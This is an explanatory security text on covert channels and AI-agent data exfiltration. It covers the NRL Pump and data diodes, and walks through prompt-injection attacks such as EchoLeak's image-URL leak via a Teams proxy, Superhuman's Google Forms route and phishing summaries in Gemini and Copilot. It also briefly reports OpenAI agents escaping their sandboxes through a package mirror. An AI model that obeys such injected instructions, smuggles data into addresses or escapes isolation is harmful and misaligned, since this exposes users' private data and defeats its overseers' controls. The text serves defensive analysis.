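Kang and Moskowitz, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), wanted reliable delivery from a less secret network, Low, to a more secret one, High. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993), they defined delivery as reliable if the sender knows either that a message arrived safely or that it must send the message again. Sending blindly through a one-way link doesn't meet this definition, and neither does letting High read messages from Low's memory, because Low cannot tell when it is safe to delete them. If High checks at fixed intervals, Low can send only one message per interval without risking a loss, and frequent checks waste processor time.

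Reliable delivery therefore requires an acknowledgement, which is a message from High to Low. Reducing it to a bare "received" removes its content, but High still controls when it arrives. A buffer between the networks helps only while it has room, because it can then acknowledge each message from Low as soon as the message is stored. Once the buffer is full, Low has to wait for High to remove a message, and hostile software on High can choose how long that takes.

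Suppose High can respond after θ seconds to signal a 0 and after 2θ seconds to signal a 1. The number of different messages that take t seconds is then N(t) = N(t − θ) + N(t − 2θ), and the method used for Secure Xenix gives a capacity of

C = (1/θ) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/θ bits per second.

Adding longer delays as further symbols (3θ, 4θ and so on) raises the capacity towards 1/θ. Since θ cannot be shorter than O, the fixed time an acknowledgement takes when the buffer has room, Kang and Moskowitz took 1/O as the worst case. If O is one millisecond, the worst case is 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate that counts as high in the Orange Book.

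### How the Pump limits the leak

Kang and Moskowitz's device, the Pump, keeps the buffer but separates the timing on its two sides:

1. Low sends a message to a trusted process on the Pump's low side and waits.
2. This process stores the message in a buffer that holds up to n messages. It acknowledges the message after a random delay.
3. A trusted process on the high side forwards the message to High and deletes it when High acknowledges it.
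4. The Pump averages High's last m response times and uses the result to set the average length of the random delay.

The aim is for Low to wait, on average, about as long as High takes to respond. Faster acknowledgements would let Low send messages faster than High removed them, so the buffer would fill and start to leak information. High would sit idle if the acknowledgements were slower.

Let H be the average of High's last m response times, q the probability that the buffer is full, s the average extra wait when it is full, and A the average random delay. Low's average wait is A + O + qs, so the Pump sets

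A = H − O − qs.

If High takes 10 milliseconds on average, O is 1 millisecond and the buffer is never full, the random delay averages 9 milliseconds.

The delays follow an exponential distribution, which Kang and Moskowitz chose over a uniform one because it has no maximum. If random delays could never exceed 18 milliseconds, for example, High could hold back a response for longer than that, and the extra wait would be an unambiguous signal to Low.

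To signal clearly, hostile software on High has to fill the buffer, but responding slowly enough to fill it also raises the average and so slows every later acknowledgement. High can bring the average back down with m quick responses, each taking θ. It must then pause for about mθ while the buffer fills, and spend at least another θ on the signal. One clear signal therefore takes at least (2m + 1)θ. If High skips the quick responses and keeps signalling, each signal still takes at least mθ and is noisier. Assuming that m is at least as large as n, Kang and Moskowitz concluded that the capacity is at most

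C = 1/(nO).

The buffer thus cuts the worst-case leak by a factor of n. With O at one millisecond and room for 1,000 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 1. A large buffer also helps the system handle uneven traffic. *The Modulated-Input Modulated-Output Model*, by Moskowitz and Kang, simulates senders that transmit in bursts and receivers with busy periods, and finds that a standard queueing model underestimates how much buffer space they need.

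The bound is less certain than its formula suggests. High could also signal by changing only the average, without filling the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz considered a full analysis of this strategy too complicated, and wrote that they "feel" the same worst case still applies. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), including both of them, later studied a specific way of signalling through the Pump. If the random delay has no maximum, this method can leak only a finite number of bits, however long it runs, though that may be enough for a key. With a maximum delay, it can leak at a steady rate indefinitely. A working Pump needs a maximum because, as Kang and Moskowitz acknowledged, the delay must eventually time out so that Low is not left waiting forever.

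### Throughput, and a simpler pump

Kang and Moskowitz expected the Pump to barely slow transfers when no hostile software is present, since High's own pace would limit them anyway. They supported this with equations but reported no measured throughput in their paper. Ogurtsov and colleagues, at the University of Arizona, objected that the Pump is very hard to analyse and instead proposed the Quantized Pump, whose leak is easy to calculate.

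The Quantized Pump also has a trusted process on each side of a buffer. Every T seconds, the high-side process sends the low-side process exactly one bit, instructing it to raise or lower the rate at which it accepts data. Nothing else passes downward, so the leak cannot exceed 1/T bits per second. Ogurtsov and colleagues compared three versions against a plain buffer that forwards messages and acknowledgements without protection. In the table, R is a fixed step in the data rate and L is the highest data rate.

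| Version | Bit says "raise" | Bit says "lower" | Throughput compared with a plain buffer | Largest buffer grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | add R | subtract R | 100% | L² |
| Logarithmic | add R | subtract twice the previous amount | 90% | L log L |
| Linear | add R | drop to zero | 45% | L |

The basic version is as fast as the unprotected buffer but may need a lot of memory, because it slows down only gradually when High stops accepting data. Its buffer can grow to ½(L/R + 1)LT. If T is one second, the top rate L is 1 megabyte per second and the step R is 10 kilobytes per second, that is 50.5 megabytes. The linear version needs only LT, or 1 megabyte, but loses more than half the throughput. All three have the same limit of 1 bit per second in this example.

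### The Pump as a product

Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, turned the idea into a design for a single box between two networks. They intended it for keeping a copy of a less secret database on the more secret side. Programs called wrappers connect ordinary applications to the Pump and work much like the proxies around a diode. The Pump's secrecy does not depend on the wrappers, so anyone can alter them without weakening it. Unlike a simple proxy, the Pump also guarantees delivery. Once it has acknowledged a message, it holds the message in storage that survives power failures, until the more secret side receives it.

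The design closes another channel by requiring an administrator to register every sender and receiver. Otherwise, hostile software on Low could find out which programs on High were running. A channel remains because the Pump has to tell Low when a connection fails, so hostile software on High could break connections deliberately as a signal. Kang and colleagues therefore imposed a minimum time between reconnections and proposed logging connections that fail often. They estimated the remaining leak at roughly one bit per connection in each such period. With 20 connections and a ten-minute minimum, that is about 0.03 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in a little over two hours.

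Kang and colleagues wrote that no secure device with realistic functions can eliminate all covert communication from High to Low. The Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* nevertheless describes the finished Pump as working "without leakage of information from the high network to the low network". The laboratory's own papers support the weaker claim that the leak is small and has an estimated limit. *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that the laboratory completed the hardware in January 2004, that about 60 units were in use, and that defence customers paid $3,000 for each.

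### A local model behind an inward diode

Suppose the owner of the small firm moves her briefing agent to a private network whose only outside connection is an inward diode. The language model has to run on her own computers, because every request to a model in someone else's data centre would send her mail out. A machine outside the diode collects her email and copies of web pages she has chosen, then sends them in. The agent writes its summary to a folder on the private network, and she reads it on a screen there.

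The hardware now enforces the inbound condition, because the agent cannot request anything. The owner can still reveal information herself. If she reads about a confidential offer in the briefing and adds the bidder's website to the collector's list, the bidder's server may record the visit.

The agent can still summarise, compare and search whatever has arrived, but it can no longer look up a company if nobody anticipated the need. The collector could follow every link in every email to give the agent more to read, but opening links automatically could do harm because some confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

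New software and model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, also arrive through the diode. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, it would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes to arrive, or 2 hours and 40 minutes with two check packets for every ten data packets. The private network can check the publisher's digital signature without contacting anyone if it already has the right public key. A valid signature shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If an update fails, the software cannot send the publisher an error report.

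The diode does not filter what it carries, so a web page containing a prompt injection arrives intact and can still falsify the briefing. Data that arrives through the diode should therefore keep its untrusted label inside the private network. The lack of an outbound path protects the confidentiality of the network's data but does not protect its integrity.

### Guards for what crosses

A cross-domain guard inspects data that passes between networks with different classification levels and blocks whatever its rules forbid. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* describes a product Nexor sells that combines a hardware diode with content inspection. Owl Cyber Defense's *Unpacking Cross-Domain Technology* promotes similar filtering that Owl sells for data entering secure networks that use AI.

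A guard can reject incoming files in the wrong format and remove macros, the small programs embedded in documents. It has the same difficulty with prompt injection as the products Willison criticised, because an instruction to the agent may be an ordinary sentence in an email.

If the owner wants to send a summary to a colleague, either she or a guard on a separate outgoing link must release it. A guard that searches for account numbers or words such as "confidential" may miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased or encoded. A narrow format is safer. If the guard accepts only five fixed status codes and sends them at fixed times, each message can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. This restriction again applies Lampson's masking rule, and it makes free-text summaries impossible.

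### Vendors' proposals for AI systems

Diode vendors gained a new argument when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package service. Writing for the diode vendor OPSWAT, Dutta (2026) reports in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that the models began probing the service on 9 July 2026 and reached the internet two days later through a previously unknown flaw in it. Dutta proposes placing the service on the models' own isolated network and supplying it with approved software through an inward diode.

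A diode would have removed the route the agents used, if their network had no other connection. The agents could then have installed only packages that someone had already chosen to copy in. The diode would not have stopped them from using shared storage to communicate between runs, since that traffic never crosses the boundary.

Dutta's claim that diodes would have blocked the attack "at every stage" goes too far. One part of the proposal keeps the original of a sensitive dataset in a protected zone and sends approved copies to the AI system through a diode. A hijacked AI system could not alter the original, but it could leak its copy if it had any connection to the internet. The diode therefore protects the dataset's integrity, but its secrecy depends on other controls around the AI system.

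OPSWAT's *The Future of Data Diodes* has a similar gap. It proposes that a company's sensitive systems send data through a diode to language models on the company's own premises, and claims that this "eliminates reverse exfiltration paths". The diode does prevent the models from sending anything back to the sensitive systems, but the models now hold the sensitive data, and a second connection from their network could let it out. OPSWAT acknowledges that a file moving in one direction can still contain material designed to influence an AI system. It proposes rebuilding every file and removing hidden or active content, but this would not remove an instruction written in plain sentences.

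### Leaks from machines with no network

An air-gapped computer has no network connection, but it still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Hostile software can create a covert channel by varying these emissions to send data to a nearby receiver. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have measured many such channels in the laboratory. The slowest carry about 8 bits per hour over less than half a metre, and some radio channels reach about 1,000 bits per second over a few metres.

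A 256-bit key takes 32 hours to leak at 8 bits per hour and about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second. At the faster rate, a one-gigabyte mailbox takes 93 days. Background noise, walls and other equipment can lower these rates outside the laboratory.

An inward diode does not block these channels, and it can let in the hostile software they need. A prompt injection alone does not give an attacker the necessary control over a computer's hardware, but an agent that is allowed to write and run its own programs could provide it. The owner can reduce the risk by denying the agent that permission and keeping telephones and other receivers out of the room.

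## Reading the web without sending requests: ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

The briefing agent cannot look up an unfamiliar company mentioned in an email if it is behind an inward diode. An agent with live web access can, but it must send the address of each page it fetches to a server, and whoever runs the server can usually read that address in a log. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is meant to allow lookups without these requests. It limits ChatGPT to searching copies of web pages that OpenAI already holds.

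### What a web address can carry

Suppose a hijacked agent can fetch any of 1,024 pages on an attacker's site, all with ordinary addresses. The attacker can see in the server log which page it chose. A choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, so each request conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Two requests allow 1,048,576 combinations, enough to encode any six-digit login code.

An address that the agent composes itself can carry far more information. Web addresses can use at least 64 different characters without special encoding, so each character can carry 6 bits and a 2,000-character address can carry 12,000 bits.

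| Secret | Requests needed, choosing among 1,024 pages | Requests needed, with 2,000 characters of free text |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 2 | 1 |
| 256-bit key | 26 | 1 |
| One-gigabyte mailbox | 800 million | about 667,000 |

The user may not notice any of this, because software often requests addresses in the background, for instance to preview a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that ChatGPT applies in its normal settings to keep private text out of addresses. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations explores the public web and records every address it finds. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

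OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them.

The crawler check blocks free text but still lets the agent choose among known pages. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, points out that this choice can still leak some bits. It suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. The benefit would depend on the size of the attacker's site. With 36 pages, each available once, a session could leak at most about 140 bits, too few for a 256-bit key, even if the attacker saw the order of the visits. With 1,024 pages, 26 visits would still be enough for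 the key, because a sequence that short would contain few repeats anyway.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode removes the live request, so a server can't see which page ChatGPT chooses. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations, including businesses, universities and hospitals. OpenAI extended it to personal and small-business accounts from 4 June. According to the announcement, browsing uses cached content "so no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". OpenAI turned off features entirely where it could not give a similarly firm guarantee.

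The first two columns below follow OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The third shows how each feature could carry data out.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How it could carry data out |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Cached pages only | Each page's address goes to its server |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or display them | Loading an image sends its address to a server |
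| File downloads for data analysis | Off | A download begins with a request, as a page does |
| Deep research, which investigates a question across many sources | Off | One task can involve many searches and page visits that the user did not choose |
| Agent mode, which operates websites for the user | Off | The agent can type private text into a form and submit it |
| Network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace | Off, and the user cannot approve it | A program can send whatever data it holds to any server it can reach |

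Deep research combines all three parts of Willison's trifecta if it can also read the user's mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack used an email that looked like routine staffing correspondence to try to get ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to an outside service. It worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI has since extended its address check to deep research, but Lockdown Mode disables the feature instead of relying on the check.

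In the same article, OpenAI shares Willison's doubts about filters and compares spotting a well-developed attack to spotting a lie. It writes that safety training makes ChatGPT refuse in most of the cases OpenAI knows about. A block on network requests is meant to stop the rest.

Lockdown Mode does not change file uploads, conversation sharing or ChatGPT's memory, and a personal user can switch the mode off for a single chat. This combination could reopen the return path that the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app used. During a locked chat, a hostile cached page might get an instruction and some private detail saved to memory. ChatGPT would then read both in a later unlocked chat, where it has live web access. Lampson's first rule, that a confined program keep nothing from one run to the next, would prevent this. A user can come close to following it by also turning memory off.

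### Testing the cache as a one-way path

A cache works like an inward diode only if nothing the agent does can reach the sites whose pages it reads. That depends partly on who fills the cache, which in this case is OpenAI. The crawler behind OpenAI's address check works without access to conversations. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI's help page for cached search, says that a page's refresh schedule depends on several things, including the site's popularity. It also lists "rarely accessed" pages among those likely to be missing or out of date.

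If the crawler returned sooner to pages that ChatGPT users had asked for, an agent's reading could cause a visit that the site's owner would see. This channel would be slow and noisy because many users would affect the crawl schedule at once, but it would still violate strict noninterference. OpenAI could close it by setting the schedule independently of what agents read.

A cache must also avoid fetching missing pages on demand, because doing so sends the request it was supposed to replace. ChatGPT's cached search does not do this, so it may fail to retrieve a missing page or tell the user that it cannot. How a store of copies obtains new material matters, as OpenAI (2026) found in July, when a package mirror intended only to supply software to isolated models also proved to be a route out of their isolation.

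When ChatGPT cannot find a page, OpenAI suggests that the user upload or paste the text, or use live search if the workspace allows it. The owner of the small firm might open the page in her own browser and paste the text into ChatGPT. This is safe if she found the address herself, but an address from ChatGPT's answer might contain something from her mail, and by opening it she would make the request that Lockdown Mode had prevented.

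Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a similar arrangement in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. By default, AWS answers searches and page requests from an index and cache inside its own systems. If a page is missing, the model may say so or answer from the best information it has. Neither response sends anything to the page's site, but the second could give the agent's owner a guess about a page the model hasn't read.

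### Old pages and hostile pages

OpenAI does not promise to refresh a page by any particular time, and search results may not show when it copied the page. Pages can be missing from the cache because a site blocks crawlers, requires a login or builds its content with scripts. New pages and pages deep inside a site are harder for a crawler to find. OpenAI therefore recommends cached search for general research on stable subjects, and advises against using it for the latest news or to prove what a page said on a certain date.

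For the morning briefing, the agent can therefore probably describe a large, long-established company that has written to the owner. But its cached pages may not show that the company filed for insolvency last night, and a small local supplier's website may not be in the index at all. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which a coding agent working from cached pages may miss an incompatible change that a software library released yesterday.

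OpenAI warns about injections in cached pages, which suggests that the pages are not sanitised before the agent sees them, contrary to Vaughan's description. Caching can prolong the danger, because a stored copy may keep hostile text that the site's owner has since removed.

### Where the boundary lies

Lockdown Mode's boundary surrounds OpenAI's network, which already holds the conversation, the model and the cached pages, whereas the diode in the previous design surrounded a network that the owner controlled. The chat window is local only in the sense that its contents stay between OpenAI and the owner. Whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models is a separate setting, which Lockdown Mode does not change. Lockdown Mode protects the owner from a stranger who plants instructions in a web page, but she still has to trust OpenAI with her mail.

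Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models have to turn on cache-only search themselves, because live access is the default, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Web search*. An older version of the search tool accepts the cache-only setting but ignores it and uses the live web, so a developer could easily write code that looks safe but still allows live access.

The documentation also advises developers to run public web searches and lookups in private records as separate requests. Information flows only inward if the program searches the web first and passes the results to a private step that has no web access. But if the program reads private records first and uses them to write the search query, the query may leak data from those records, even though the steps are separate.

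### Apps and unexpected routes

Apps connect ChatGPT to other services, such as a company's calendar or shared files, and are the main exception to the block on outside contact. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that personal accounts in Lockdown Mode could still use connectors that work from synced data. OpenAI already holds a copy of that data, so a query triggers no live request, just as reading a cached web page doesn't. The mode blocked live connectors and any action that writes to an outside service.

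In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps stay on. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps, even for reading, because a query sends information to whoever runs the app, just as a web request sends information to whoever runs the site. For trusted apps, OpenAI considers reading less risky than writing, and recommends writing only where administrators are confident that no attacker can see the effect. An entry in an internal calendar might qualify, but not if it invites an outside guest, because the calendar would then email the details to that person.

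OpenAI's test depends only on which people can see the result. A note in a folder that only trusted colleagues can open would pass, but it could fail the reader condition if a colleague's agent reads the folder and can send email.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings. OpenAI also says that unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques may still pose a risk. The Hacker News (2026) reported one such flaw in ChatGPT, discovered by the security company Check Point, that could leak messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. OpenAI fixed it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point had got around Lockdown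 Mode itself through a feature for previewing web pages. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw.

The November flaw was a route that the fixed rules had missed. It did not depend on manipulating the model or a filter into not enforcing them, so it does not undermine the case for blocking requests by fixed rules. Lampson acknowledged the same weakness when he doubted that anyone could list every channel in a complex system, and ChatGPT gains new features far more often than an operating system did in 1973.

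### Who gains from the exchange

In its announcement, OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, whom Willison quotes, says the tradeoff is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or the data they handle puts them at higher risk. Willison infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT in its normal state does not robustly protect its users against a determined attacker.

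The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* says the setting removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. It still recommends the setting to anyone who handles sensitive data, a much larger group than OpenAI has in mind. Neither the article nor OpenAI gives figures for how many tasks fail, and the loss varies greatly by task. With the setting on, the owner could still ask ChatGPT to summarise uploaded emails and add background from cached pages, which is most of what the briefing agent does. ChatGPT could do almost nothing to help a user book a flight, because booking means sending private details to a website.

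### Chrome's read-only and read-writable sites

An agent in a web browser has to send some requests to be useful, so Google designed limits on where they can go. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design, which sorts origins (roughly, websites) into two groups for each task. The agent may read content from a read-only origin, and it may also click and type on a read-writable one. Chrome does not show the model content from any other origin, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is allowed to read.

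Suppose the agent collects ingredients from three recipe sites and fills a basket at an online grocer. With r read-only sites and w read-writable ones, the number of directed routes by which the agent can carry data from one site to another is

w(r + w − 1).

Here r = 3 and w = 1, so there are three routes, all ending at the grocer. If the agent could type on all four sites, there would be twelve. A hostile recipe page could then get the agent to copy data from the grocer, such as the user's home address, into a form on the recipe site. The division prevents this because the agent has no permission to type on that site.

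"Read-only" is looser here than in the Bell-LaPadula rules, because opening a live page still sends its address to the site. Chrome, much like ordinary ChatGPT, limits this by accepting an address written by the model only if it is known to be public. A recipe site with 1,024 public pages could still receive up to 10 bits each time the agent opened one. In Lockdown Mode the site would receive nothing, but the user would have to fill the basket herself.

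The agent could also leak private information through the grocer's site. If the site displays customer reviews, private text that the agent types into one becomes public. Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user's permission before it sends a message, completes a purchase or takes another consequential step, so that the user decides whether to release the information.

Chrome enforces its groups of sites more reliably than it decides which sites belong in them. The planning model, which reads web pages and may be hijacked, proposes sites, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. When the agent tries to visit a new site, Chrome leaves this decision to a variant of another AI model, whereas Lockdown Mode leaves no such decision to a model. Chrome's gating model receives only a description of the proposed action, not raw web content, so an attacker cannot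 write to it directly. But the attacker might get the planner to propose a hostile site for a reason that sounds relevant.

Parker reports that the first version of the system tracked only the read-writable group, because Google wanted to learn how the restrictions affected real tasks. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, describes tests of several browser agents soon afterwards, in late January and early February 2026. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one site from reading another's data. An agent that reads both sites can carry data across for an attacker, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) write that in several products the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

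Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across sites in the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they found the conditions such a theft would need if an injection succeeded. This is evidence that Chrome's separation between sites was still incomplete, but it doesn't show that an attack would have got past Chrome's other checks.

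## A chat window that fetched images: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The program that displays an agent's chat window may have a network connection even if the agent has none, so output shown only to the user can still reach outsiders. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. The attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the victim did not have to open it or click on anything.

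Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which took five months to fix it. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found related problems in May. The final fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows a lower score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, based on harm to confidentiality but none to integrity.

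Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers would have found this hard to check. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

### How an answer left the screen

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. Copilot could read the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history. When the user asked a question, it retrieved whatever seemed relevant and passed it all to the language model. A stranger's email could therefore reach the model alongside confidential files. People outside the organisation could not use Copilot, and it could not send email on its own, so the chat window seemed to be its only sink.

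Copilot's chat window was a web page. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, which marks headings, links and images in plain text, and the user's browser turned the Markdown into a formatted page. To show an image, a browser requests it from the address in the text, without waiting for a click. The hostile email contained instructions for Copilot to include an image whose address held the most sensitive information Copilot could find. When the browser requested the image, it would send that information to the attacker.

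Microsoft had three defences against this:

| Defence | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Stop emails that contain instructions to an AI | The email phrased its instructions as if to a human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some |
| Approved-site list | Stop the browser from loading images from other sites | A service on the list would fetch pages from any site |

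The approved-site list, known as a content security policy, came closest to a fixed network rule. It had 29 entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch any web address it was sent. The browser could request an image from Teams without violating the policy, and Teams would then contact the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

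A list of this kind controls only where a request goes first. Lampson's transitivity rule also covers the next step, so Teams had to be either confined or trusted. Microsoft had reason to trust that Teams was not malicious, but it also needed assurance that Teams would not forward requests. Removing Teams from the list would not have been enough, because Ravia's team had already found a SharePoint service that did the same thing, although that route worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

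### An approved site that stored the data

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a similar flaw, but the approved site did not need to forward anything. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened hostile email. The assistant's answer contained an image address that pointed to Google Forms, a service for collecting questionnaire responses.

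Superhuman's list allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can accept a response through its web address alone, so when the browser requested the "image", it submitted a completed form. The attacker owned the form and could read the responses. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and PromptArmor also extracted the full text of several emails containing financial, legal and medical information.

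PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features the following Monday and began releasing fixes a day later. The two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026. Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address during a search, so data could leak without an image. In April, PromptArmor reported that the Google Forms route also worked in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI has since closed it.

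An approved site can also change hands. Willison describes a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, whose list of approved sites still included an expired domain. In a demonstration, security researchers registered the domain and received customers' data from the agent.

An approved-site list therefore prevents leaks only if no site on it forwards requests or stores them where an outsider can read them, and no domain changes owner. Reddy and Gujral predict that a strict list would have stopped EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments. Their prediction holds only for a list that meets these conditions. The list's maintainer would need to know every feature of every site on it, including features that other companies add later.

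### What makes a display inert

Let N(x) be the set of network requests that a program makes when it displays an output x. Anyone who receives those requests can learn something about x if N(x) differs from N(y) for some other output y. Noninterference therefore requires N(x) to be the same for every output. Loading the company's logo with each answer would meet this requirement, but would still reveal that the agent had answered. The simplest rule that reveals neither is

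N(x) = ∅ for every possible x.

A display that follows this rule is inert, and only an inert display counts as a write-only sink. Allowing even one image breaks the rule. If the agent can choose whether to show one fixed picture from an attacker's server, each answer reveals one bit to the attacker, and 20 answers are enough to leak a six-digit login code.

Microsoft's link filter was a weak way to make the chat window inert because it had to recognise every form of link that the browser would understand, and it missed some. A safer design permits only a short list of formatting, such as headings and bold type, and shows everything else as plain text. Running the display in a process with no network access adds protection in case the formatting code has a bug.

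Each way of restricting a display costs the user something:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | Image requests and clicks on links | Headings, tables, charts and pictures |
| No remote images | Requests that happen without a click | Photographs, maps and logos from emails and websites |
| Links shown but not active | Requests caused by a click | Quick access to sources, since the user has to copy each address |
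| Images only from a server that checks a signature | Requests to addresses the model has made up | Any image that nobody has signed in advance |

A display without remote images can still show a chart if the answer contains the image data. Plain text is inert only if the viewer does not turn addresses into links or load previews of them. The signed-image server that Reddy and Gujral suggest does not make a display fully inert, because the agent can still choose among signed images. If the server already holds the images, however, it can supply them without revealing the choice to outside sites, as with ChatGPT's cached browsing.

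The owner of the small firm would lose little by reading her briefing as plain text. If it mentions an invoice, she can find the original email in her mailbox. But someone who wants an assistant to compare sofas would lose the photographs, which may be most of the answer's value. As a middle course, PromptArmor (2026) advised the software company Notion to stop its AI from automatically displaying outside images in draft emails, and to ensure that its image server could not redirect requests to sites outside the approved list.

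The rule also applies to any program that opens the output later. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Although the user was the only recipient, the messages could contain external images, so opening one could send private data to an attacker. Similarly, a briefing saved as a web page can load images when the owner opens it in a browser, even if her briefing folder has no network connection.

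### The reader as a carrier

A reader can still act on what an inert display shows. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes an email with hidden text that altered the summary written by Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The summary ended by warning the user that their Gmail password had been compromised and giving a telephone number to call. The attack needed no link or image, so it would work just as well in plain text. A victim who called the number might then read out a password. Google responded that it had updated its models to identify such instructions, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* adds that Google had not seen the trick in real attacks.

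The security company Permiso found a similar flaw in Copilot that could also leak private data. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports tests of three ways to summarise an email. Copilot in Teams followed instructions hidden in the email most readily, while the summary button and side panel in Outlook resisted them more often. In some tests, Copilot added a false security alert with a link whose address contained material from the user's recent Teams conversations. Clicking the link would have sent that material to the attacker. Permiso reported the flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 11 March.

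Other demonstrations ask the reader to do more than click:

- **Running a command.** iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* describes summaries that tell the reader to run a harmful command. The method did not always work, because the summariser sometimes mixed the command with the page's visible text.
- **Filling in a form.** In Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, an assistant responds to a shopping request with a file that looks like an Amazon checkout page and asks for a password and credit card number.

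People can also carry instructions in the other direction, from a website to an agent. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on public websites that opened the visitor's assistant and submitted a prompt designed to change its memory. Unlike the demonstrations above, these buttons were already in use. Microsoft also warns that attackers can persuade people to paste such prompts. The owner could likewise pass on an injected instruction by copying a paragraph from her briefing into an assistant that can send mail.

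There is less evidence about how often people follow instructions in a poisoned summary. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) cautions that manipulated output does not by itself show that users act on it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice manipulation by giving 303 participants tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using agents the researchers had compromised. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything unusual and 2.7 per cent correctly described the attack.

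An alert that interrupted participants' work raised the share who noticed something to 25 per cent. The share rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent when participants were writing a cover letter, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a faulty letter is easier to spot than a false email. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw each warning, so these comparisons are less certain than the finding that few people noticed. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the system more.

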